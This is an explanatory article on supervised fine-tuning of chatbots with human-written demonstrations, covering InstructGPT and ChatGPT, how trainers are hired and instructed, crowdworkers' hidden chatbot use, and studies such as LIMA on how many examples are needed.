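# Supervised fine-tuning with human trainers: its effects on the quality, humanlikeness, accuracy and reasoning of chatbot text

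## What it means to train a chatbot on answers written by people

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a language model into a chatbot by training it to imitate example answers. In the original form of the method, a company hires people to write answers to the kinds of requests users make, then trains the model to reproduce what they write. These workers are often called AI trainers, though research papers also call them labelers, annotators or contractors. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT, announced in January 2022, and for ChatGPT, released on 30 November of that year. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026), Lambert reports that developers of modern chatbots still start with SFT, although other models now write much of the example text.

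### What a base model does

A language model reads and produces text in tokens. A short word is usually one token and a long word several. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. In the first and by far the largest part of its training, a model learns only to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Each training step adjusts the model slightly to make the actual next token more probable. A model with no further training, such as GPT-3 from 2020, is called a base model.

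Nothing in that training marks a question as something to answer. On a web page, the line "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" might come before an answer, but it might equally be in a list of household questions, followed by another question. So a base model given that line as a prompt may continue with "How do I get red wine out of a carpet? How do I get ink off a leather sofa?" This is a good prediction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to remove the wax.

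OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, shows what GPT-3 produced when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It produced four similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random web page.

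Even without this training, a language model can often answer questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 a short computer program and asked what one list in it was for. The model produced four multiple-choice options, but on other tries with the same prompt it answered about half the time. Users could improve the odds by starting the prompt with a few questions and answers, which made another answer the likely continuation. Two of the InstructGPT researchers competed to find the best such opening, each experimenting for an hour. But this method requires users to know how to write a request as an unfinished document.

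### Earlier attempts

The alternative is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning is "supervised" when each example includes the output the developer wants. In SFT for chatbots, each example is a prompt paired with an answer to imitate, called a demonstration. The model still predicts one token after another, but it now trains on text in which answers follow requests.

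Chatbot builders first trained their models on human conversations. Facebook's BlenderBot of 2020 learned partly from conversations that crowdworkers had held with one another. In 2021 two research groups built FLAN and T0 by fine-tuning models on collections of public datasets for tasks such as translation, classification and reading comprehension, with plain-language instructions added. This became known as instruction tuning, and several studies found that it also improved a model's results on tasks outside the training collection.

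The weakness of those datasets was their choice of tasks. Researchers had designed many of them so that a computer could mark the results, but few paying customers want that kind of task done. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up about 18% of the requests that OpenAI's customers sent, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Versions of GPT-3 that the team fine-tuned on FLAN or T0 did slightly worse on customers' requests than a version fine-tuned on trainers' answers. OpenAI had also found in 2021 that a small, carefully chosen set of human demonstrations reduced a model's harmful output.

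### The three stages of InstructGPT

OpenAI wanted demonstrations for the requests its customers actually made, but at first it had few of these because people seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3. Trainers therefore wrote the requests as well as the answers. OpenAI fine-tuned a first model on this material and released it to customers as a beta in early 2021, then took requests for its later work from what they typed into the model's test page. The training method that followed had three stages.

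1. Trainers wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce the answers. This is the SFT stage.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a trainer ranked between four and nine answers that models had produced. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The training raises the number for the answer that the trainer preferred, relative to the one ranked below it.
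3. The fine-tuned model generated its own answers to about 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept it close to the SFT model, because the reward model is only an approximation of what trainers like and an algorithm can push its score too far.

Stages 2 and 3 together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is the best-known kind of preference training, which is training on judgments of which of several answers is better. Reinforcement learning (RL) more broadly is any training in which a model produces its own answers and an algorithm adjusts the model according to the score each answer receives. The score can come from a reward model or, for a mathematics problem, from checking the result.

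In SFT, the model learns to copy one particular answer token by token, and a set of good demonstrations contains no examples of what to avoid. Preference training works on whole answers, as Lambert points out, and it includes poor ones, so it also discourages some kinds of answer.

Most of the demonstrations used to train InstructGPT answered prompts written by trainers, although accounts often describe them as answers to real user requests. Of the 12,725 prompts in the SFT training set, trainers wrote 11,295 and customers wrote 1,430. The trainers' number is somewhat inflated, since OpenAI built several training examples from a single instruction by attaching different worked examples to it. Half of the answers to trainer-written prompts were 18 tokens (about a dozen words) or shorter, unlike the long, structured replies that people now associate with chatbots.

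The SFT stage also took very little computation. For the largest model it used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second), compared with 60 for RL and 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. OpenAI concluded that its procedure mainly "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out by prompting. If that is right, trainers' answers should change how a model responds much more than what it knows.

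### How trainers wrote ChatGPT's conversations

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in the same three stages, starting from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series. The main change was in the demonstrations, for which trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the AI assistant (OpenAI, 2022). Unlike a single request and answer, a conversation can show how to handle a follow-up question or an objection to the last reply. OpenAI then converted the InstructGPT demonstrations into the same dialogue format and mixed the two sets.

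The model still processes a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends. After SFT, the model is likely to follow the marker that opens the assistant's turn with an answer, and it stops at the marker that closes the turn. People therefore don't have to write a request as an unfinished document for the model to complete.

OpenAI gave trainers access to model-written suggestions to help them compose the assistant's side of the conversations. The post includes no figures on how often trainers used these suggestions, or on how many trainers and conversations there were. "Human-written" is a loose description of ChatGPT's demonstrations, because some unknown part of the wording probably came from an earlier model, with a person's approval.

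For the later stages, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, randomly selected a model-written message, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It then used reward modeling and RL as before, and went through the process several times.

### Helpful, fluent, humanlike, true

People who call a chatbot's writing good may mean any of several qualities, and training can improve one without improving another.

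An answer is helpful if it does what the user wanted, in a form the user can act on. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave to raters list clear language, answering the question the person meant to ask, and not rambling. Fluency means only that the sentences are grammatical and follow from one another. Humanlikeness can mean two things. Perceived humanlikeness is how often, or how strongly, readers take a text for a person's work. Measured humanlikeness is how closely the text's statistics (grammar, vocabulary, variety) match those of human writing. The two can differ because readers may judge by cues that have little to do with these statistics.

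An answer is true if its statements are correct. Ouyang and colleagues distinguished truth from honesty. Measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with what the model "believes", and they saw no way to determine what it believes. A false or unsupported statement presented as fact is commonly called a hallucination, though some studies use the word more narrowly.

Suppose a camper high in the mountains asks whether to boil an egg for more or less time than at home, and gets this reply: "A bit less, actually. Water boils at a lower temperature up there, so it's ready sooner. Knock a minute off and you'll be fine." The reply addresses the question, tells the camper what to do, reads smoothly, and sounds like a friend who has done this before. But it is wrong, because although water does boil at a lower temperature at altitude, this makes the egg take longer to cook.

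An answer has to be true to help the camper. But a rater scores only what is visible on the page, and one who has never cooked at altitude, or who has forty more answers to get through, may well mark this false reply as helpful. Most of the evidence on helpfulness consists of such ratings.

### Which stage gets the credit

ChatGPT's users have only used the result of all its training stages combined, and finished systems reveal little about the effect of any single stage. For example, OpenAI published a comparison in which it asked InstructGPT and ChatGPT about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT generated a description of how excited Columbus was, as if the visit had happened, while ChatGPT generated a correction noting that he died in 1506. The comparison doesn't show whether the new conversations written by trainers caused this difference, because ChatGPT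 also had a different starting model, new rankings and further rounds of RL.

Results for the separate stages of training are more informative, and OpenAI released some for InstructGPT, averaged over three model sizes. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, GPT-3 made something up in 41% of cases, the model after SFT in 8%, and the finished InstructGPT in 17% (the paper has 21% for the finished model). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3 scored 0.22, the SFT model 0.21 and InstructGPT 0.41, although Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement in human ratings small but significant. Someone comparing only GPT-3 with the finished InstructGPT could attribute the TruthfulQA gain to the demonstrations, when it appeared only after the later stages, and would underestimate how much the demonstrations improved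 summaries.

A model's name doesn't reliably show how it was trained. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models it sold in January 2022 with a slightly different method from the one in the InstructGPT paper. It later disclosed that several of its instruction-following models had been trained without RL, using only SFT on human demonstrations and on model answers that trainers had rated 7 out of 7. Before that disclosure, outside researchers had attributed the behavior of one of these models to RL.

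The training stages have since become harder to separate. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 whose makers published every step, went through SFT on about a million examples, most of them written by other models, then training on about a million preference pairs, then RL on problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek alternated SFT and RL for its reasoning model R1, and took most of the examples for the second SFT round from the output of the model that RL had produced. In a pipeline like that, SFT passes on what a model learned through RL, and a trainer may have written none of it. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), work on reasoning and on agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) often skips preference training and goes straight from an instruction-tuned model to RL.

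The best evidence on the effects of trainers' answers therefore comes from experiments that either stop after SFT and compare the result with the base model, or change only the demonstrations. Outsiders can run these experiments on open models, but mostly not on the leading commercial chatbots, because, as Lambert notes, the companies have not released full details of the training.

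## Hiring trainers and telling them what a good answer is

A company that wants demonstrations has to find people to write them, test the candidates, explain what a good answer is, and check the results. OpenAI published a good deal about how it did this for InstructGPT, including its screening criteria and an excerpt from its instructions.

### Recruiting and screening

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing website Upwork and through Scale AI, which supplies workers to label data. The same team wrote demonstrations, ranked answers for the reward model, and did the main evaluations of the finished chatbot. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with trainers who worked full-time.

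Candidates first took a test with four parts:

1. They flagged sensitive passages in a set of prompts and answers, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as abusive, sexual or political text. OpenAI compared their flags with those of its researchers.
2. They ranked several model-written answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and OpenAI again measured how often they agreed with researchers.
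3. They answered a few sensitive prompts that called for careful handling. Researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
4. They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average score of 6 on the third, but these cutoffs were soft and the final choice was subjective. OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively spot offensive text about many groups, but it could not legally hire on demographic criteria, so it used the fourth part instead.

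So the test favored people who were tactful and shared the researchers' judgment. Only the ranking exercise could show whether a candidate noticed factual errors, and there accuracy was one of several parts of "overall quality". No part of the test covered specialist knowledge; instead, OpenAI generally told trainers to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for.

Nineteen trainers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three quarters of them were under 35. Nine in ten had a university degree, but none had a doctorate. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups at 22% each (about four people), followed by Americans at 17%. All 19 said the instructions were clear, 17 said the pay was fair, and 6 found the work repetitive. The survey is weak evidence about working conditions because the employer ran it and fewer than half of the team replied.

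### What the instructions have to settle

Suppose a customer asks for a product description that lists three health benefits of a herbal tea, and the trainer can find good evidence for only one. A trainer who puts helpfulness first may list all three, while one who puts truthfulness first will list only the supported benefit and perhaps explain why. Both could reasonably think their answer was good, so the company has to tell trainers which quality matters more.

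OpenAI told trainers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data for InstructGPT, including the answers they wrote for it to learn from. In the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues describe these later priorities as what they really cared about.

The helpfulness-first rule can't fully explain why the SFT model failed to improve on GPT-3 in the TruthfulQA test. OpenAI collected the rankings under the same rule, and the score rose after the stages that used them.

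OpenAI put helpfulness first because otherwise it would have had to decide when a model should refuse. A refusal that suits one customer's product may be a nuisance in another's, and a model that learns to refuse some requests may start refusing harmless ones too. OpenAI left these decisions for later work, so InstructGPT followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

Even in the evaluations, trainers could prefer a less truthful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less accurate, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That question also implies a polite, businesslike tone, which people expect from a customer assistant.

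Small points in the instructions can affect how a model answers. Ouyang and colleagues told trainers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on easy questions. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it generated a long passage about unpredictable factors. They think InstructGPT learned to hedge through the reward model, so the example concerns trainers' rankings more than their demonstrations.

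The researchers revised the instructions throughout the project and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that the resulting data reflects their own preferences as well as the trainers'.

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected chatbot training data for anyone to use, had more detailed rules about style. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) includes the full guidelines. Volunteers writing as the assistant had to be friendly, stay polite to rude users, explain jargon and avoid typing errors. If a user wanted an opinion, they had to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting any. They had to state only what credible sources had verified, or warn the user if they couldn't. When ranking replies, volunteers had to place one that admitted ignorance below a correct one but above an incorrect one.

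The project's guidelines called for concise replies, but the page where volunteers typed them had a progress bar to encourage longer ones.

Rules like these affect how human the demonstrations sound. On medical, legal and other risky topics, volunteers had to tell the user that the assistant, as a language model, might be wrong. They were writing in the role of a machine, and in tidier prose than most people use in conversation, so a model can imitate their answers closely without sounding much like them.

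### How often trainers agree

When two InstructGPT trainers compared the same answers, they agreed on which was better 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time. OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same suppliers without giving them a screening test. This group produced no training data, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. These figures don't show that screening made trainers more consistent, though it may have improved the team in other ways.

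People given the same instructions can differ over how much detail a reader needs, or whether a small error matters more than a clumsy explanation. In an earlier study of summaries that Ouyang and colleagues cite, even the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so carelessness is probably not the main cause of the disagreement among trainers.

Many prompts have no single ideal answer. A demonstration records what one trainer chose to write, without marking which parts any competent writer would have included and which came from that trainer's habits.

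OpenAI often could not see where its trainers disagreed, because it saved money by having only one person label most comparisons. To check whether the trainers' preferences had much in common, it divided the trainers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the trainers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The small gap suggests that the trainers mostly shared the same tastes and differed over particular answers, though all of them had passed the same test.

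Disagreement also makes trainers' work hard to check. Researchers often check it by giving some tasks to several people and mixing in tasks that already have a trusted answer. This suits short labeling tasks better than open-ended conversations. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers rate one another's conversations, but the ratings matched the researchers' own spot-checks poorly. Part of the difficulty was that better conversations made it harder to choose between the model's replies. The researchers still got their results without sophisticated quality controls.

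### Volunteers and employees

Demonstrations can come from volunteers, as OpenAssistant's did, or from a company's own staff instead of paid contractors. In 2023, the software company Databricks had its employees write the training data for a chatbot model called Dolly 2.0. Many earlier open models had been trained on ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI's terms forbade using to build competing products. Databricks wanted a model that businesses could use freely, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023).

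| | InstructGPT | OpenAssistant | Dolly 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | About 40 contractors | More than 13,500 volunteers | Thousands of Databricks employees |
| Answers | About 13,000 prompts with demonstrations | 69,614 assistant replies, some of them synthetic | 15,015 prompts with answers |
| Incentive | Pay | Points and public leaderboards | A contest |
| Main checks | Screening test, feedback from researchers | Ratings by other volunteers, moderators, automatic filters | Edits by colleagues |

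OpenAssistant split each conversation into small tasks, so that one volunteer might write a question, another the reply, and several more rate or rank it. Volunteers earned extra points when others ranked their replies highly, and lost points when others marked their messages as spam. Moderators had a separate "Trollboard" listing the users with the most complaints against them.

A project that doesn't pay people has less control over what they do. Many volunteers said replying as the assistant was the most enjoyable task, but it took thought and often research, whereas anyone could write a question. Of the 66,497 conversations in the dataset, 52,159 consisted of an opening question with no reply, and only 10,968 were complete. A few very active people contributed a large share of the text. According to Kilcher and colleagues, 89% of contributors were men and the median age was 26, so the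 data probably overrepresents the interests of young men who follow AI.

Databricks had a similar problem with its workforce. Ali Ghodsi, its chief executive, told Tech Brew that the 5,000 employees worked in 40 countries but were mostly men in technology, with very few doctors or musicians. Management ran the writing as a game in which employees also improved one another's examples, and Search Engine Journal reported that the incentive was a contest.

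Databricks kept its guidelines for Dolly short so that more employees would finish, and warned that this might have made the answers less rigorous. Employees wrote in eight categories, seven of which came from the InstructGPT paper. They could not use generative AI, or any website except Wikipedia. Halfway through, the company let them answer colleagues' questions, provided they chose ones they could reasonably expect to get right. Databricks later deleted records in which the answer was identical to the instruction.

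Closer supervision is possible on a project the size of *FaithDial* (2022), a dataset of conversations in which people look for information. Workers had to pass a 20-question test and then a pilot round. A linguistics student reviewed about ten of each worker's tasks every day and rejected poor ones, while software checked for passages copied from the source text.

### Copied, rushed and machine-written answers

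Copying and rushing are old problems in paid online work. Since ChatGPT's release, workers have also been able to get a fluent answer from a chatbot in seconds. OpenAI let ChatGPT's trainers use model-written suggestions, but a buyer who pays for human writing may receive machine text without knowing it.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were using language models to write their answers. They paid workers $1 to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They then trained a classifier to distinguish summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed from ones that ChatGPT produced for the same task. It labeled 21 of the 46 new summaries as machine-written, or 15 under a stricter threshold, so they estimated that 33% to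 46% were machine-written. The estimate is very uncertain because the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 20% to 45%.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes and found that workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries. Pasting alone was weak evidence of chatbot use, because many workers had pasted passages from the abstract. But most of the summaries that the classifier flagged shared little wording with the abstract, so their pasted text had probably come from a chatbot. Workers typed five summaries without pasting, and the classifier judged all five to be human-written.

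In a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) recruited workers through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants. They estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a chatbot for the same kind of summary. They then tested several ways of preventing this with 720 more workers. Estimated chatbot use was 27.6% when they did nothing, and 15.9% when they told workers directly not to use chatbots and showed the abstract as an image so that its text couldn't be copied. Just asking for a summary "in your own words" made little difference.

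Asking workers afterwards was unreliable. Strong evidence, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, identified 31 users, of whom only 11 admitted it.

The machine-written summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the human ones, but they resembled one another much more closely. A reviewer who reads one answer at a time may therefore readily approve machine text and miss the loss of variety, which is visible only across the whole collection. The ban also had a drawback, because among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those by workers who had received the direct request kept fewer key terms.

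By the summer of 2025, the rate of apparent chatbot use depended heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged respondents who admitted using a chatbot or whose pasting suggested it, which came to 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure probably includes other kinds of bad work, since some people may have ticked "yes" without reading the question, and 41% of respondents there had closely related internet addresses.

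When the researchers disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, chatbot use seemed to fall, but people did not necessarily write careful answers instead. Of the respondents, 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Another 14% sent no keystroke data, which suggests they had switched off the script that blocked pasting.

Unusual speed is probably a better sign of rushed work than of chatbot use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had paid crowdworkers for free-text answers. Of the 44 who had noticed chatbot use, 28 mentioned unusually fast work as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's study, the suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. Six of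 the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot use had kept the suspect answers in their data without any special treatment.

OpenAssistant banned volunteers who pasted in ChatGPT's replies. It also searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model," which could have flagged honest volunteers who followed the guidelines by warning users that the assistant was a language model. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledged that some machine-generated text probably remained.

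All these measurements come from short tasks or surveys with anonymous workers, so they don't show how often trainers on long contracts, whom researchers know and can question, submit a chatbot's answers as their own. A screened team may do this less often, but a buyer can't assume that people wrote everything it paid them to write.

### Specialists and scoring criteria

By 2026 companies were buying much of this work from professionals. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day each, but the average doesn't account for hours worked or differences in pay between professions. Lora Kelley's feature describes white-collar workers teaching models to do their own jobs, and calls it gig work. Gig workers take projects as they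 come, usually with no promise of another. InstructGPT's trainers, by contrast, were generalists who worked full-time on one project.

Some specialists now write a rubric of scoring criteria instead of answers. For a question about selling a rental property, a tax accountant might require that the answer treat past depreciation correctly, warn about the filing deadline and invent no exemptions. Another model scores each of the chatbot's answers against the rubric, and reinforcement learning uses those scores to train the chatbot.

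A rubric accommodates the disagreement among trainers better than a demonstration does, because answers with quite different wording can all score well. In SFT, the model would copy the accountant's phrasing along with the tax advice. A rubric uses the accountant's knowledge without giving the model any of the accountant's text to imitate, so the model's style has to come from its earlier training or from whatever the criteria reward.

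## Choosing which demonstrations to train on, and how many

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 demonstrations. In 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities trained a chatbot on 1,000, and in 43% of comparisons people liked its answers at least as much as GPT-4's. A year later, Tülu 3 used about a million. The numbers differ partly because developers want different things from SFT. A small set can teach a model to answer in an orderly, courteous way, but a developer who also wants it to improve at math or programming has reason to add more.

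### The prompts OpenAI used

Trainers wrote three kinds of prompts for InstructGPT. For some, they made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For others, they wrote an instruction and several worked examples of it. They based the rest on what people applying for access to GPT-3 had said they wanted to do with it.

In Ouyang and colleagues' breakdown of the prompts used to train the reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 8.4% were chat. These figures are a good guide to what customers wanted, but trainers wrote most of the SFT prompts, which had a somewhat different mix. In 27% of the SFT prompts, the answer had to come from text supplied in the prompt, compared with 19% of the reward model's training prompts. That may be one reason why the SFT model made things up much less often than GPT-3 on such tasks. About a quarter of the SFT prompts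 set an explicit condition, such as a maximum length, and fewer than 1% contained sensitive material.

OpenAI removed prompts that began with the same long passage, took no more than 200 from any one customer, and filtered out personal information. It also split the data by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training set and the test set. If a shop owner sent 40 requests for descriptions of scented candles, and 35 went into training and five into the test, the model could do well on those five by reusing what it had learned from near-copies. Its score would then be weak evidence of how well it would serve a new customer.

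### LIMA's 1,000 examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tested how far a small set could go. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training or RL. They wrote only a fifth of the examples themselves:

- 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, half of them on science and technical subjects
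- 200 how-to articles from wikiHow
- 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum for creative writing
- 50 examples from a public collection of language tasks
- 200 prompts that the researchers wrote and answered

The researchers wanted varied questions but answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. They took top-voted answers from Stack Exchange and discarded any that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person, or dependent on other people's replies. They chose the Reddit material by hand, because popular posts there are often jokes. They wrote their own answers in an even tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. People wrote nearly all of this text, but the filters removed much of what makes a forum post sound like a particular person.

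Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers and judged 25 excellent and six failures.

LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 model-written examples. This comparison is more useful for judging SFT than those with commercial chatbots, which had different base models and further training. But Alpaca differs from LIMA's data in style and source as well as size, so Zhou and colleagues ran separate tests on a smaller LLaMA model. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

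A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher for helpfulness, as graded by a chatbot, than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. It also scored higher than a model trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, although the two sites differ in other ways too. Training on up to sixteen times as much Stack Exchange data did not improve the score. But the extra examples all came from the same source, so they may have added few new kinds of task, and a chatbot's helpfulness grade could easily miss a gain in accuracy.

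Adding a few demonstrations of a missing type had a large effect. LIMA was trained on 1,000 examples, none of them conversations, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test chats. After the researchers added 30 conversations and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46 turns.

One of these chats, with the version trained on 1,000 examples, shows that a helpfulness grade can miss a factual error. LIMA first described Neil Armstrong taking his first step on the Moon. When the user asked for an eyewitness account, LIMA wrote one in which Buzz Aldrin stepped out first and Armstrong followed.

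### Does SFT teach only style?

Zhou and colleagues collected their examples to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They suggest that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, the first stage, and that alignment then teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use with people. If so, a rather small set of demonstrations should be enough, and they took LIMA's results as strong support for the hypothesis.

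In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 Chat, a tuned model from Meta, answer 1,000 prompts. They then checked how highly the base model ranked each token of the answers, given the same prompt and the answer so far. The base model ranked the token first in 77.7% of positions and in its top three in 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", while words that carried facts were usually ranked first. Llama 2 Chat had preference training as well as SFT, but two models tuned only with SFT gave similar results.

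This method helps the base model by giving it the start of an answer. The model might have followed the bare question with another question, but after "Thank you for asking! The" it will most likely continue with an answer. Counting tokens also treats them all as equally important, though one wrong digit can ruin a calculation. The results are good evidence that the base model already had most of the facts in these answers, but they don't show that tuning makes little difference to the user.

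Lin and colleagues also skipped training and put three carefully styled examples and some rules in the base model's prompt. On their own test, this matched or beat some tuned models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the same prompt in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 scores a first reply and a follow-up from 1 to 10. Llama 3 8B with the prompt scored 6.84 on first replies and 4.65 on follow-ups, while Meta's chatbot version of the model scored 8.29 and 7.42.

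Meta's version had gone through more than SFT, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, using between 3 and 4,000 of them. With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on first replies, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. When they put the three answers in the prompt without the questions, the newer Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.83, close to the 6.95 it scored with both. This small difference fits the idea that examples mainly teach the form of an answer.

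The main objection to the hypothesis is that it rests on tests of conversation. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned several base models on up to 10,000 examples of tasks such as math, coding and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy kept rising roughly in line with a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. Under such a law, each further gain of the same size takes more examples. If b were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6.

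The researchers then sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data.

They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school math problems. On new problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the math copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, it rated the LIMA copy's answer better in 84.4% of cases and the math copy's better in 0.24%. This undermines part of the original case for LIMA, because a chatbot can do well on a preference test because of its manner even when most of its answers are wrong. On the multi-step questions, though, the judge favored the more accurate model.

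*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also concluded that alignment is not entirely superficial. It defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model could gain by changing only its last layer, and found that this was not enough for reasoning tasks.

Some of this dispute is about words, since the original hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with something measurable:

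C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model with weights θ

The program might contain a prompt, some compressed demonstrations to train on, or a set of changes to the weights. In this version, the hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but a very long one otherwise. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked, whose lengths give an upper limit.

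On the same kind of math problems, the base models tested got between 2.6% and 29.6% right. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and larger programs added little. For a smaller model, SmolLM3 3B, the score kept rising until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes.

These results support the broad claim that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs, and are consistent with the finding that the last gains take far more data. They don't show that SFT teaches only style, because the new definition doesn't refer to style, and a few hundred bytes could convey a method of working as well as a tone. The measure also leaves out the effort of finding the program, which is much of a developer's work.

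### When more examples help

Recent experiments disagree about the best number of examples, mostly because they measured different things. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model to use information in documents it was given. The model scored 13.7 before training, 20.2 after 1,000 synthetic examples and 22.8 after 9,625, and its score was still rising. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) instead tested how well models recalled facts, and found that performance peaked at 240 examples and often fell as more were added. The extra examples in the first study gave the model more practice at a skill, whereas the extra factual questions in the second seem to have interfered with what the models could already recall.

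Both the choice and the number of examples matter. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) ranked examples by how much each one helped a model with hard prompts when shown as a worked example. Training on the top 15% gave the highest score, and adding lower-ranked examples reduced it slightly. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compared sets of 10,000 to 30,000 examples and found that larger sets were generally better, but some smaller sets with more varied wording in the answers beat larger, more uniform ones.

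### Answers written by people and by models

Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up. A model can draft thousands in an afternoon. To test whether the model's examples are as good, researchers have to use the same prompts for both, because model-written datasets usually differ from human-written ones in their prompts as well as their answers.

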